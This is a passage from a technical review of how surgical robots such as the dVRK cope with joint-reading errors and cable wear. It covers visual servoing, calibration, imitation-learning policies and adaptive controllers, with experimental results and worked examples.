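The camera-guided controller reached its goal up to roughly the predicted limit. At 75 degrees, the median run still ended 1 mm from the goal, but at least a quarter of the runs ended more than 2 cm away. Beyond the limit, the tool circled the goal without reaching it.

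The errors in the last column are large even when every joint reading is correct, because the controller closed only a sixth of the gap between the tool and its goal at each step. When the goal moved, the tool trailed it by more than a centimetre. This lag hardly matters for picking up a block, but it would for cutting along a line. Closing more of the gap at each step would reduce the lag but leave less margin before the controller became unstable.

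A real dVRK had to grasp a suture thread at 20 different points with jaws that opened no more than 20 degrees. With a fixed calibration, the robot narrowly missed every time. The new controller succeeded 17 times, and an older controller from the same group, which also tracks the lumped error but has no stability proof, succeeded 19 times. Most of the difference came from moments when the software lost track of the tool. The software relied on blue markers painted on the instrument, and Joglekar and colleagues call tracking the biggest bottleneck. The hardware test used the robot's existing errors and did not follow them as they grew.

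### Training on simulated joint errors

A policy can also learn to combine joint readings with images by practising on many faulty robots in simulation. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in two stages in *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning*. First, a "teacher" policy learned by trial and error to guide a simulated dVRK along recorded paths. It received the true joint positions, which only a simulator can supply, and stayed within about 0.6 mm of those paths.

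A "student" policy then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions from information that a real robot has, namely recent joint readings and the image positions of five points on the instrument. In each simulated run, the software shifted every joint reading by a random amount of up to 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees), which stayed constant throughout the run. Because the shifts changed between runs, the student could not memorise them and had to rely on the image to find them. Its average error in simulation was about 1.2 mm.

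Yan and colleagues transferred the student to a real dVRK, where it had to follow an operator's recorded path to place a peg on an upright stick. They then moved the whole task sideways, so that the arm had to bend differently and its joint errors changed. For comparison, the robot also replayed the recorded path without a camera.

| Sideways shift | Policy with camera | Plain replay |
|---|---|---|
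| −4 cm | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| −2 cm | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| None | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| +2 cm | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| +4 cm | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| +6 cm | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Plain replay did better near the original position because the recording contained the operator's compensation for the robot's errors there. A few centimetres away, that compensation was wrong and replay failed every time. The camera was an advantage only once the errors had changed enough to outweigh the student's own imprecision.

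The random shifts used in training resemble the steady part of the error that wear causes, but they were small. Typical roll and wrist errors in the Berkeley peg-transfer study were three to five times the largest shift. Yan and colleagues also left out errors that vary with position or earlier motion, and they did not test a second instrument or an ageing one.

Success also fell when the camera moved, even though its position had varied during training. It dropped from 19 of 20 to 13 of 20 when the camera shifted by 3 cm, and to 8 of 20 when it turned by 10 degrees. With the same changes, a standard imitation-learning policy that worked from whole images fell to 7 of 20 and 3 of 20.

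### Calibrating from the endoscope

*SurgCalib* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the camera's position relative to the robot from ordinary endoscope video and the robot's joint readings. The method needs no coloured spheres or depth camera, so staff could repeat it in the operating room. The software first estimates the instrument's position from a few recognisable points, then renders a realistic image of the instrument and adjusts the estimate until the image matches the video. Because the shaft always passes through the incision, the estimated positions must also pivot about a single point. Finally, the software finds the one shift and rotation that best align the positions reported by the robot with those estimated from the video.

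Wu and colleagues fitted this correction to one video of 1,000 frames from a first-generation da Vinci and applied it unchanged to four others. Over all five videos, the average tool-tip error across the image was 2.06 mm for the left instrument and 1.9 mm for the right, compared with 5.98 mm and 4.75 mm in three dimensions. Most of the error was therefore in depth, which is hard to measure with a single camera.

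A tool that is 5 or 6 mm off target is too far away to grasp a thread open-loop, but it might be close enough for visual servoing to take over. Paradis and colleagues trained their policy on starting points up to 5 mm from the target, but these were offset only sideways.

The method also produces a single fixed correction, which cannot follow a joint error that varies as the arm moves. Wu and colleagues saw the error change during the videos and suspected that it depended on the arm's position, a link they had not modelled. They have tested the method on only one type of instrument, since each new type needs its own computer model.

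### Blood, smoke and poor light

Most of these experiments gave the camera a clear view. Paradis and colleagues used red blocks on a red board to make the image harder to interpret, but there was no liquid or smoke. Any control loop that depends on a camera can fail when the image is poor, and during surgery the image is often poor when accuracy matters.

In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much such conditions impair software that finds the tools in an image. They recorded the movements of a da Vinci robot over animal tissue and replayed them with fake blood, artificial fog or a dimmed camera light, so the tools were in the same places each time and only the viewing conditions differed. The scores measure how much the software's outline of the tools overlapped the true one, where 1 is a perfect match.

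| Condition | nnU-Net, trained on clear images | UNet++, trained on clear images | UNet++, trained on all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.969 |
| Blood | 0.752 | 0.931 | 0.966 |
| Fog | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.969 |
| Low light | 0.678 | 0.782 | 0.941 |

Two networks that were equally good on clear images performed very differently on images with blood, so a test in good conditions does not show which is safer. Training on images of blood and fog removed almost all of the loss of accuracy. Low light remained harder because some of the detail was missing from the image. Teams in a related competition achieved similar results for blood and fog by adding simulated disturbances to clear images, but they knew in advance which disturbances to expect. None of these tests used a moving robot, and a network can have a high overlap score and still be off by a few pixels at the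 tip of the jaw.

Joint readings can help a network find a tool in smoke. In *Synthetic and Real Inputs for Tool Segmentation in Robotic Surgery* (2020), a network received the camera image and an outline of the tool simulated from the dVRK's joint readings. Smoke reduced its performance by 2.3 percent, compared with 4.46 and 15.07 percent for two networks that used only images. But on a worn robot, the simulated outline would be in the wrong place, so it would help least when the camera has the most error to correct.

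Hidden parts of the tool are a greater problem for control than for finding its outline. The same study found that occlusion had little effect on finding the outline. But when Yan and colleagues hid two of the five points their policy tracked, its success fell from 9 of 10 attempts to 3. With four points hidden, it failed every time. It coped better with added random errors of about five pixels, succeeding in 8 of 10 attempts.

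*Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (Fan, Eagleson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test. On pig spleens outside the body, supplied with synthetic blood, a dVRK sucked away the blood with one arm and sealed the wound with the other, using a hook that passed an electric current through the tissue to heat it. The software calculates a confidence score for each point it tracks on the tools. If the score for the main point is too low, it uses a neighbouring one. If it loses the tool altogether, the robot pauses for up to three seconds or moves 3 mm to bring the tool back into view, and stops if neither works.

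Smoke, electrical sparks and pooled blood all lowered the tracker's confidence during sealing. Fan and colleagues had planned for this, so the robot used visual servoing only to line up the hook, then burned the tissue open-loop, following precomputed strokes without the camera. Steady joint errors should matter little, since each stroke began near a point the camera had just checked and the wounds were no more than 10 mm long. Slack could matter more, because the hook rose and came down again between strokes.

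### Depth and delay

The hook had to stay just above the tissue, but the system had no three-dimensional model of the surface, so the robot lowered each tool slowly until a network detected contact in the image. The network worked well on dry tissue but sometimes falsely detected contact while the tool was still above a pool of blood. The strokes followed a flat plane and covered an average of 82.9 percent of the bleeding surface in seven wounds. Coverage was below 70 percent in three of them, which Fan and colleagues attribute mainly to the shape of the surface. In one deep cut, the hook got stuck. These failures came from missing depth information, so a new instrument would have had the same trouble.

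Delay can destabilise a loop that works well with fresh images. If the machine that removes 70 percent of the miss with each correction receives images that are two corrections old, the program keeps responding to the original 3 mm after the tool has moved. The miss goes from 3 mm to 0.9, −1.2, −3.3 and −3.9 mm, and the swings keep growing. With images this old, each correction has to remove less than about 62 percent of the miss for the tool to settle. A controller can tolerate more delay by making smaller corrections, but the tool then takes longer to reach its target.

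Better image processing can add to the delay. When Paradis and colleagues used one network, the robot made 15.6 corrections a second but failed in about 3 percent of transfers. With eight networks it did not fail, but it made only 7.1 corrections a second. They chose four because the robot did not fail with four in that test either, and it made ten corrections a second. A depth camera would have allowed only 1.6 corrections a second, since the robot has to stop for each depth image.

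Fan and colleagues' tracker processed about seven frames a second from a video running at 30. They made the corrections smaller near the target. The slow tracking limited how fast the robot could work and restricted their tests under continuous blood flow, when the view changes fastest.

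## Do policies learned from demonstrations survive a change of hardware?

Visual servoing needs a target that engineers can define in advance, such as a peg or a point on a thread. Nobody has a formula for the right movement at every moment of tying a knot, so researchers use imitation learning for longer tasks. In *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a dVRK to lift tissue, pass a needle and tie knots despite its unreliable position readings.

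Their network receives four images at a time, two from the stereo endoscope and one from a large off-the-shelf camera on each instrument. Each movement it outputs specifies a position, an orientation and a jaw angle for both arms. The network is an Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), which outputs a chunk of consecutive movements at once, here 100. One person recorded all the demonstrations over several days: 224 of lifting the corner of a rubber pad, 250 of picking up a needle and handing it to the other arm, and 500 of tying a knot.

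Many imitation policies also take joint readings as input. Kim and colleagues left them out of the input because they were inconsistent, but the policy still depends on them. The network learns to reproduce positions recorded from these readings, and the robot uses the readings to carry out each command.

The worst readings come from the set-up joints, which have no motors. Staff move them by hand to position each arm, and only potentiometers measure them. Kim and colleagues cite errors of up to 5 cm in the dVRK's calculated tool position, and the error changes when somebody repositions an arm. Like cable wear, this makes the same command put the tool in a different place.

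### Where to go, or how far to move

Kim and colleagues compared three ways of expressing a movement:

- *Camera-centred* actions are absolute. They give the point and angle that the tool should reach, measured from the tip of the endoscope.
- *Tool-centred* actions are relative. They give the change from the tool's current position and orientation, measured along the tool's own axes.
- *Hybrid-relative* actions measure the change in position along the camera's axes and the change in orientation from the tool's current orientation. If *p* and *R* are the tool's current position and orientation, and *p′* and *R′* the desired ones, the action is (*p′* − *p*, *R*ᵀ*R′*).

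Suppose the readings were exact during the demonstrations, and the tool moved from 30 mm to a needle at 50 mm. An absolute policy learns to go to 50 mm, and a relative policy learns to move 20 mm to the right. The table shows the tool's true position after one such command, starting again from 30 mm.

| Change since the recording | "Go to 50 mm" | "Move 20 mm right" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 mm | 50 mm |
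| Every reading is 4 mm too high | 46 mm | 50 mm |
| The tool covers 90% of the distance the readings indicate | 45 mm | 48 mm |
| The joint has 1.5 mm of slack and last moved left | 48.5 mm | 48.5 mm |

With the 4 mm offset, the tool starts at a reading of 34 mm. The relative command adds 20 mm, so the tool stops at a reading of 54 mm, where its true position is 50 mm. The offset cancels because it affects the start and end readings equally: (50 + 4) − (30 + 4) = 20.

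Relative commands do not cancel a 10 percent scale error, but they limit it to the 20 mm movement rather than the whole 50 mm. They also do not correct for backlash, because the motor has to take up the slack whether commands are relative or absolute.

Relative movements cancel only part of a constant error in a joint angle. A one-degree error at the pivot shifts a tip 100 mm away by about 1.7 mm. The same error would turn a relative movement of 20 mm by one degree, so the tip would miss by only 0.35 mm. The network can then use new images to correct the remaining error, if it has learned what to do when a tool stops slightly short.

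### Moving the arms

Kim and colleagues first tested the action types without a policy. They steered the tool along a path shaped like an infinity sign, and the robot replayed the recording. They then shifted the arms to each side, which moved the set-up joints, and replayed it again. These are the typical deviations from the original path:

| Action type | Original arm position | First shift | Second shift |
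|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-centred | 0.6 mm | 1.9 mm | 2.8 mm |
| Tool-centred | 0.9 mm | 0.9 mm | 0.7 mm |
| Hybrid-relative | 0.9 mm | 0.8 mm | 0.8 mm |

Absolute commands were slightly better than relative commands until someone moved the arms. After the second shift, the error of the absolute commands more than quadrupled, while the relative commands were about as accurate as before.

The difference was much larger for trained policies. Before the tests, the team inserted the instruments through oversized holes in a plastic dome, so the arms were only roughly where they had been during the demonstrations.

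| Policy | Tissue lift | Needle pickup | Needle handover | Complete knot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-centred | 0/10 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/20 |
| Tool-centred | 10/10 | 9/9 | 5/9 | 18/20 |
| Hybrid-relative | 10/10 | 9/9 | 9/9 | 18/20 |
| Hybrid-relative, no instrument cameras | not tested | 9/9 | 6/9 | 4/20 |

With absolute actions, the tools almost always missed their targets and often hit the pad. The demonstrations may have made this worse because they were recorded on several days. If the offset differed between days, no single absolute position was right for all of them.

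Relative actions alone were not enough. Without the instrument cameras, which hospitals rarely use, the success rate for knots fell from 90 to 20 percent. The rate was also 20 percent when the team kept the cameras and hybrid-relative actions but replaced ACT with another type of network.

These tests are good evidence that a policy can keep working when the readings shift. But the shift came from the set-up joints and mostly produced the kind of steady offset that relative actions cancel. A stretched cable can also cause such an offset, but the experiment did not vary backlash, which a loose cable causes. Kim and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that removing and reinstalling the instruments did not significantly affect the policy. They did not compare new instruments with worn ones or measure wear.

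### Eight gallbladders and 24 tool changes

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to a longer procedure by adding a second network above the first. The upper network uses the images to choose the next step and sends it to the lower network as an instruction in words. If a tool is in the wrong position, it sends a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower network converts the instruction and the images into motion.

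The system's eight successes covered only the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal, and all were on pig gallbladders outside the body. None of these gallbladders had been in the training data, and nobody had to intervene. The robot corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. A video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows a clip applier overshooting its target and then returning to it. A worn cable could cause the same kind of miss, and the same correction might fix it.

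*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants recorded more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours of motion. In 28 percent of the demonstrations, they deliberately started with the tool in a bad position and showed how to recover.

The procedure has 17 steps: one grasp, six clips, two cuts, and a return to the starting position after each clip or cut. The returns give someone time to load a clip or swap the clip applier for scissors. One arm uses both tools, so it needs three swaps per gallbladder, or 24 across the eight tests. The policy therefore worked even though tools were removed and reattached. Using a different copy of the same tool would be a harder test. Hansen and colleagues list the instrument models, but not how many copies they used or how worn these were.

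All the recordings came from a single dVRK-Si, a research version of a later da Vinci model. Work on one gallbladder could take several hours, so the instruments probably wore down over the 34 sessions unless the team replaced them. Researchers could estimate the tools' true positions from the images in the data set, compare them with the positions calculated from its joint readings, and check whether the difference grew from one session to the next. Hansen and colleagues suggest using the data to train software that locates tools, but they report no measurement of drift.

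### Suturing with different tools

In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) created a standard test in which a dVRK-Si picks up a needle, passes it through both sides of a wound in a practice pad and ties a knot. They recorded 1,890 demonstrations, including 454 recoveries, and varied the arm positions, the pad, the needle and the angle of the instrument cameras.

The best of their four policies, an ACT network with relative actions, completed three of ten sutures without help. When a step failed, a person reset the robot so that the team could still test the next step. The table shows the results under other conditions.

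| Condition | Needle pickup | Needle through wound | Pulling through | Knot | Whole suture | Mean error at entry point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 9/10 | 8/10 | 4/10 | 9/10 | 3/10 | 1.5 mm |
| New wound shapes | 5/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 0/10 | 1.2 mm |
| Darker light from the side | 3/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 | 2.2 mm |
| Switched tools | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 | 1.1 mm |

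For the last row, the team switched the forceps on the left arm and the needle driver on the right. The policy still put the needle through the wound accurately, but it usually failed to pick up the needle, pull it through or tie the knot. Gripping matters in all three steps, so the cause may have been the shape or appearance of the jaws more than errors in the tip's position. A larger general-purpose policy, π0, did lose accuracy with the switched tools, with its mean error at the entry point rising from 1.9 to 3.1 mm.

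A worn instrument poses nearly the opposite problem, because it looks the same but moves differently. The tool test therefore shows how fragile these policies are but reveals little about wear, which Haworth and colleagues did not measure.

### Policies that use only the endoscope

*Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites calibration drift as a reason to leave joint readings out of the policy's input. The robot assists a surgeon operating on the bowel. The surgeon points an instrument at a section of bowel, and the robot grasps that section. Once the surgeon takes hold of the other end, the robot pulls the bowel straight and keeps it taut. The policy takes only stereo endoscope images as input and outputs small displacements. It extends ACT with a separate sub-network for each phase of the task.

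After training on 120 demonstrations in a model abdomen, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 of 20 for plain ACT. With new grasping points, dim light, partly hidden bowel or a slightly different camera angle, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and plain ACT in 6 of 20. Without further training, the policy also succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on pig bowel outside the body. After the team added 50 demonstrations from varied camera angles, it succeeded in 18 of 22 attempts from angles it had not encountered. The team also tried it in living pigs and showed two successful runs, but did not give a success rate. Some grasps in the living pigs failed because the policy could not judge depth.

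Mazza and colleagues did not test whether the policy tolerates drift, and their robot was unlikely to drift much. They used a UR5e, an industrial arm with motors in its joints, to hold a keyhole grasper. Hwang and colleagues found much larger errors in the cable-driven wrist of a da Vinci instrument than in the motorised joints that swing and slide its shaft. The UR5e's own controller also still uses joint readings to carry out each displacement, even though the network does not receive them.

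A more radical approach is to record demonstrations without a robot. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a surgeon operated on a live rabbit using instruments fitted with a recording device. A policy learned from the recordings then controlled two robot arms as they removed the appendix from other rabbits. The hardware changed completely between demonstration and use, and the recordings contained no errors from a robot's cables or joints.

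The policy completed the operation in three of four live rabbits. In the fourth, a safety controller stopped one arm near its joint limits before the policy moved it. All four trials took place on one day, and the policy controlled the robot for 66 seconds in total. The result suggests a policy can transfer to a different machine, but the trials were far too short to reveal gradual wear.

### Training on 20 kinds of robot

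A policy trained on many robots may rely less on the peculiarities of any one of them. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, assembled 780 hours of video and motion recordings from 20 types of medical robot and more than 50 institutions. They created GR00T-H by further training an existing general-purpose robot policy, GR00T-N1.6, on 601 hours of real surgical tasks.

All the recordings use relative actions, so the network does not have to learn each robot's geometry. The robots share most of the network, but Nelson and colleagues gave each robot configuration its own output layer to produce the final movements, because cable stretch, hysteresis and wear differ between individual machines. That layer reflects a particular machine at the time of recording, so it can become outdated like any other calibration.

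Nelson and colleagues tested GR00T-H on the SutureBot task. During the evaluation, cable wear shifted the instruments' kinematics, and the team had to replace the instrument cameras with slightly different ones. GR00T-H, the original GR00T-N1.6 and ACT each made one attempt in every arrangement of robot, pad and needle before the team moved on to the next. The comparison was fair because all three used roughly the same hardware at each stage. The table shows how many of 20 attempts were still successful after each step of the task.

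| Policy | After needle handover | After needle through wound | Whole suture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-H | 20 | 12 | 5 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| ACT | not stated | 4 | 0 |

ACT had completed three of ten sutures in the earlier study. Nelson and colleagues attribute its decline to the hardware changes and suggest that varied training made GR00T-H more resilient to gradual hardware drift. This is the most direct claim so far that training on many robots helps a surgical policy cope with wear.

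The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that GR00T-H sutured better than ACT on a worn robot with new cameras. Nelson and colleagues did not report how far the instruments' kinematics had shifted or how GR00T-H performed before the wear. It might have completed five of 20 sutures on fresh instruments too, or completed ten and lost half its success to wear.

The new cameras could explain much of ACT's decline. In the earlier study, ACT failed every attempt at a complete suture when only the lighting changed. In another test by Nelson and colleagues, with an unfamiliar wound and different lighting, the average success rate per task was 54 percent for GR00T-H, 30 percent for GR00T-N1.6 and 5 percent for ACT. GR00T-H tolerates visual changes better, which would have helped with the replacement cameras even if it had no special tolerance for stretched cables.

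Varied training did reduce the amount of demonstration needed to teach the policy new tasks. With about two hours of suturing demonstrations, GR00T-H performed as well as ACT did with six. In a separate comparison, it also outperformed GR00T-N1.6 on all three robots, including one for which it had only 22 minutes of demonstrations. A hospital might therefore be able to update such a policy with a short set of new demonstrations when an instrument changes, but Nelson and colleagues did not test this on the same robot before and after wear.

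They screened versions of GR00T-H in a video simulator described in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025). The simulator had learned from SutureBot recordings how the image changes after each command. Screening in it saves time on the real robot, but the simulated robot responds as the real one did during recording, so a policy could do well in the simulator and still fail on the real robot once its cables had stretched.

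### A minor problem, or an untested one?

There is a good case that drift matters little to these policies, because relative actions remove most of a steady offset and frequent images let the robot correct much of the rest. The best support comes from Paradis and colleagues, whose visual policy worked with three differently worn instruments, although it made only the final corrections to conventionally planned movements. Learned policies also have more pressing weaknesses at present. GR00T-H failed to complete 15 of 20 sutures, and in separate tests on pork it cut the thread in only five of 20 attempts. Most of these failures would probably have happened even with perfect cables.

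But most of the trials were too short to reveal drift. ACT's ten sutures in the original SutureBot test took about half an hour in total. At the rate the unloaded RAVEN-II's shoulder lost accuracy, a tip 100 mm from the joint would shift by less than 0.1 mm in that time. The dVRK may drift faster or slower, but a test of this length would still reveal little about months of use.

The number of trials is also small. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Detecting a drop in the success rate from 95 to 85 percent with reasonable reliability would take about 140 attempts before the wear and 140 after it.

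For slow movements in clear view of a camera, drift is probably a minor problem, because the robot can correct a small miss before it does any harm. This is less certain for a cut or a needle puncture, which the robot cannot undo, and for a robot that carries out much of a long sequence of movements before using new images.

A direct test would keep the policy and cameras fixed and measure the tip error of several instruments at regular intervals, from first use to last. Fitting a new instrument at the end would show whether any lost performance returned. Nelson and colleagues' robot became worn during their evaluation, but without these measurements they could not separate the effects of the cables from those of the cameras.

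## Can a controller safely keep learning while it operates?

Engineers finished training the suturing and gallbladder policies before testing them, so the policies stayed the same even if the cables later stretched. A controller that keeps learning during an operation can start the next movement with the right correction already in place, even if blood has since covered the camera lens. But if it learns something false, it carries that mistake into the next movement too.

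The main methods differ in how much of the controller they change.

| Method | What changes during use | What the controller has to sense |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered offset | A few numbers that describe the miss | The tool and its target, usually by camera |
| Adaptive control | Physical parameters, such as a joint's response or a cable's friction | Motor positions and the tool's true motion |
| Fixed network with memory | The network's inputs and internal state, but not its weights | Motor angles and torques, plus tip positions during an initial test motion |
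| Quick refitting | The weights of a model or of a small correction to it | A few minutes of recordings that include the quantity to predict |
| Continued policy training | All the weights of the policy | A score for how well each action worked |

### A running estimate of the miss

The simplest adaptive controller stores a correction and adds a share of each new miss to it:

*b*(*n* + 1) = *b*(*n*) + *g* × *e*(*n*)

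Here *n* is the movement number, *b* the stored correction, *e* the miss that remains after applying it, and *g* the share of the miss that the controller corrects each time. This is the human learning model with perfect retention.

Suppose wear shifts the tool by another 0.02 mm on every block transfer, and the controller corrects 10 percent of the miss each time.

| Transfers completed | Miss without correction | Stored correction | Remaining miss |
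|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 mm | 0.07 mm | 0.13 mm |
| 20 | 0.40 mm | 0.22 mm | 0.18 mm |
| 50 | 1.00 mm | 0.80 mm | 0.20 mm |
| 100 | 2.00 mm | 1.80 mm | 0.20 mm |

The miss settles at 0.2 mm because the controller then corrects 10 percent of it, or 0.02 mm, per movement, which is the amount wear adds. In general, the miss settles at the drift per movement divided by *g*, the fraction corrected, so correcting half of each miss would reduce it to 0.04 mm.

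A faster rate also makes the controller follow measurement noise. If the camera's measurements of the miss scatter by *σ*, this noise makes the tool's position scatter by *σ* × √(*g*/(2 − *g*)). The table assumes *σ* = 0.5 mm and the same drift as before.

| Share corrected each time | Lag | Scatter from noise | Typical miss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 mm | 0.05 mm | 1.00 mm |
| 10% | 0.20 mm | 0.11 mm | 0.23 mm |
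| 20% | 0.10 mm | 0.17 mm | 0.19 mm |
| 50% | 0.04 mm | 0.29 mm | 0.29 mm |
| 100% | 0.02 mm | 0.50 mm | 0.50 mm |

Real wear is probably much slower than in this example. At the rate the loaded RAVEN-II shoulder lost accuracy, a tip 100 mm from the joint would shift by about 0.0007 mm during a ten-second transfer. A controller could then correct only 1 percent of each miss and still lag by 0.07 mm, with a scatter of 0.04 mm. A controller that tracks only wear can therefore learn slowly, which also limits the error that a few misleading measurements can cause.

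Richter and colleagues track the lumped error with a more elaborate filter of this kind. Before each new image, the filter scatters its guesses at random around their previous values, and the width of the scatter plays the role of *g*. A wider scatter lets the estimate change faster but makes it noisier. The filter processed 24 images a second with painted markers and 10 with a neural network that found the tool. Its dVRK test consisted of two one-minute recordings, so it shows that the filter can follow errors that change as the arm moves, but not that it can follow wear over months.

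### Adaptive control with a stability proof

Adaptive control updates the parameters of a model of the robot, using a rule that engineers derive from a stability proof. The idea is easiest to see with a single direction of motion. Suppose the controller commands a speed *u* and the tool moves at *k* × *u*, where wear has changed *k* to an unknown value. The controller has an estimate *k̂*. To follow a target moving at speed *v*, it commands

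*u* = (*v* + *λe*)/*k̂*,

where *e* is how far the tool is behind the target and *λ* sets how hard the controller tries to catch up. Meanwhile, it changes its estimate at the rate

d*k̂*/d*t* = −*γue*,

where *γ* sets the speed of learning. If the tool falls behind while moving forwards, it is responding less than expected, so the estimate falls and the commands grow. With a commanded speed of 10 mm per second, a lag of 0.5 mm and a *γ* of 0.01, the estimate falls by 0.05 per second.

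The proof uses the quantity *V* = *e*²/2 + (*k* − *k̂*)²/(2*γ*), which combines the tracking error with the error in the estimate. The first term changes at the rate −*λe*² − (*k* − *k̂*)*ue*. The update rule makes the second term change at +(*k* − *k̂*)*ue*, so the (*k* − *k̂*)*ue* terms cancel and *V* changes at the rate −*λe*². *V* therefore never rises, and the tracking error shrinks to zero.

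The proof assumes that *k* stays constant, that nothing pushes on the tool and that the sensor measures its position correctly. Software also has to keep *k̂* from reaching zero. If *k* drifts slowly, a small tracking error remains, much like the lag in the filter. The proof shows only that the tool will follow its target, so the estimate can still settle at a wrong value.

For a robot with several joints, *k* is replaced by a matrix called the Jacobian, which converts joint speeds into tool speeds. *Force/Torque-Based Kinematic Adaptation for Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2026) derives an update rule for a general robot arm that holds a tool of uncertain shape. Such rules usually require engineers to know the form of the matrix, with only some of its parameters unknown. *Lyapunov-Based Deep Learning Control for Robots with Unknown Jacobian* (2025) extends the approach to deep neural networks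 for cases where the form is unknown. Neither paper concerns surgical robots. The stability proof by Joglekar and colleagues does, but it covers a controller whose own parameters never change.

The closest hardware test used a bendable, cable-driven arm designed for keyhole procedures. In *Tendon friction compensation and slack avoidance for trajectory tracking control*, Du, Hao and colleagues (2025) calculate the force for each cable from a model of the arm. One adaptive component estimates the friction along the cables while the arm moves, and another adjusts how strongly the controller reacts to disturbances. A cable cannot push, so when the calculated force is a push, the controller pulls the opposite cable instead of letting the first go slack.

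Adaptation reduced the average tracking error from 0.90 to 0.42 percent without a load, and from 4.29 to 1.47 percent with a 50 g weight on the arm. The improvement under load is encouraging because the controller needed no retraining for the weight. But the arm had cable-force sensors, and an external camera system tracked a marker on its tip. The experiment tested adaptation to friction and load, but did not follow the cables as they aged. *Adaptive fuzzy control for tendon-sheath actuated bending-tip system with unknown friction* addresses friction that changes over time in a flexible endoscope and includes a stability proof, but tests the controller only in simulations.

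### A fixed network that infers the machine's condition

A network can respond to a changed machine without changing its weights if its inputs include information about the machine's condition. *Shaft-Configuration-Adaptive Catheter Tip Position Estimation via Motor-History Conditioned Residual Learning* (Zhang, Yip and colleagues, 2026) tested this on catheters that carry an ultrasound probe into the heart. Cables bend the tip, and its response to them depends on how the rest of the catheter curves through the body.

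The robot first bends the tip outwards and back in eight directions. A network condenses the motor angles and torques from this sweep into a short list of numbers, *z*, which then stays fixed. During later motion, a recurrent network updates its internal state *h* from each new set of motor measurements *x*:

*h*(*t*) = *F*(*h*(*t* − 1), *x*(*t*), *z*)

The software estimates the tip position by adding a correction computed from *h* to a geometric model's prediction. Here *z* describes the current set-up, and *h* tracks hysteresis from recent movements.

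Zhang and colleagues tested four catheters, each bent in 16 ways.

| Estimate | Typical tip error |
|---|---|
| Standard geometric model | 8.1 mm |
| Geometric model with a separate fit for each bending direction | 7.0 mm |
| The same model plus a network without *z* | 5.4 mm |
| The same model plus a network with *z* | 3.3 mm |
| The same, on a catheter left out of the network's training | 3.7 mm |

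The sweep made a large difference, and the network performed almost as well on a catheter it had not encountered. For a robot with worn instruments, this suggests that engineers could train one network on many instruments, then use a short test motion to adapt it to the instrument on the arm. However, disposable catheters do not age over many operations, so the experiment tested differences between catheters rather than wear. The 3.3 mm error is also well above the 1 mm that robotic surgery requires.

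Besides motor measurements, the sweep needs an electromagnetic sensor to measure the true tip positions used to fit the geometric model. Afterwards the robot can work without that sensor, but if the shaft moves, the software cannot detect that *z* is out of date.

Another way to prepare a fixed network is to train it to recover from tracking errors. In *Reference-Augmented Learning for Precise Tracking Policy of Tendon-Driven Continuum Robots*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this by adding constant offsets, regular oscillations and random drift to the target paths used in training. On a real cable-driven arm with three bending sections, this reduced the average position error by 50.9 percent compared with training on the original paths. However, the training did not include drift in the robot's cables. In *Learning-Based Dynamics Modeling and Robust Control for Tendon-Driven Continuum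 Robots* (2026), the same group reports that a fixed controller coped with loads that were absent from its training. Both controllers tolerate change but do not keep learning during operation.

### Refitting quickly

If a fixed network is not accurate enough, engineers can refit it with new data. Meta-learning prepares a network for this by training it on many machines. Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that have a low average error on all of them. Meta-learning instead looks for weights that have a low error after a small adjustment to each machine. It minimises the sum of

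*L*ᵢ(*θ* − *α*∇*L*ᵢ(*θ*)),

where *L*ᵢ is the error on machine *i*, ∇*L*ᵢ is the direction in which changing the weights increases that error fastest, and *α* is the size of the adjustment. On a new or newly worn machine, the software takes the same step, *θ* ← *θ* − *α*∇*L*(*θ*), using a small set of fresh recordings.

Tests of meta-learning on cable-driven surgical robots are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from a simpler method of quick refitting on the dVRK. *Estimation of Trocar and Tool Interaction Forces* (Wu, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020) calculates the force on an instrument from the torque of its motors. A large network, trained on about an hour of free motion, predicts the torque each movement needs when nothing touches the tool. Any additional torque should come from contact. But the rubber seal in the cannula also grips the shaft, so the method counted the seal's friction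 as contact at the tool.

Wu and colleagues left the large network unchanged and trained a small one to predict its error, so that the sum of the two predictions matched the measured torque as closely as possible. With just under four minutes of recordings, this took 39 seconds, compared with 66 minutes to train a large network from scratch on the same data. The torque measurements came from the motors, so the robot needed no external sensor.

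When the tool moved freely inside a plastic abdomen, the large network alone gave false force readings of 1.6 to 3.2 N, depending on the direction. Adding the small network reduced these to 0.8–2.0 N, or to 0.7–1.2 N if the large network had already trained with a seal in place.

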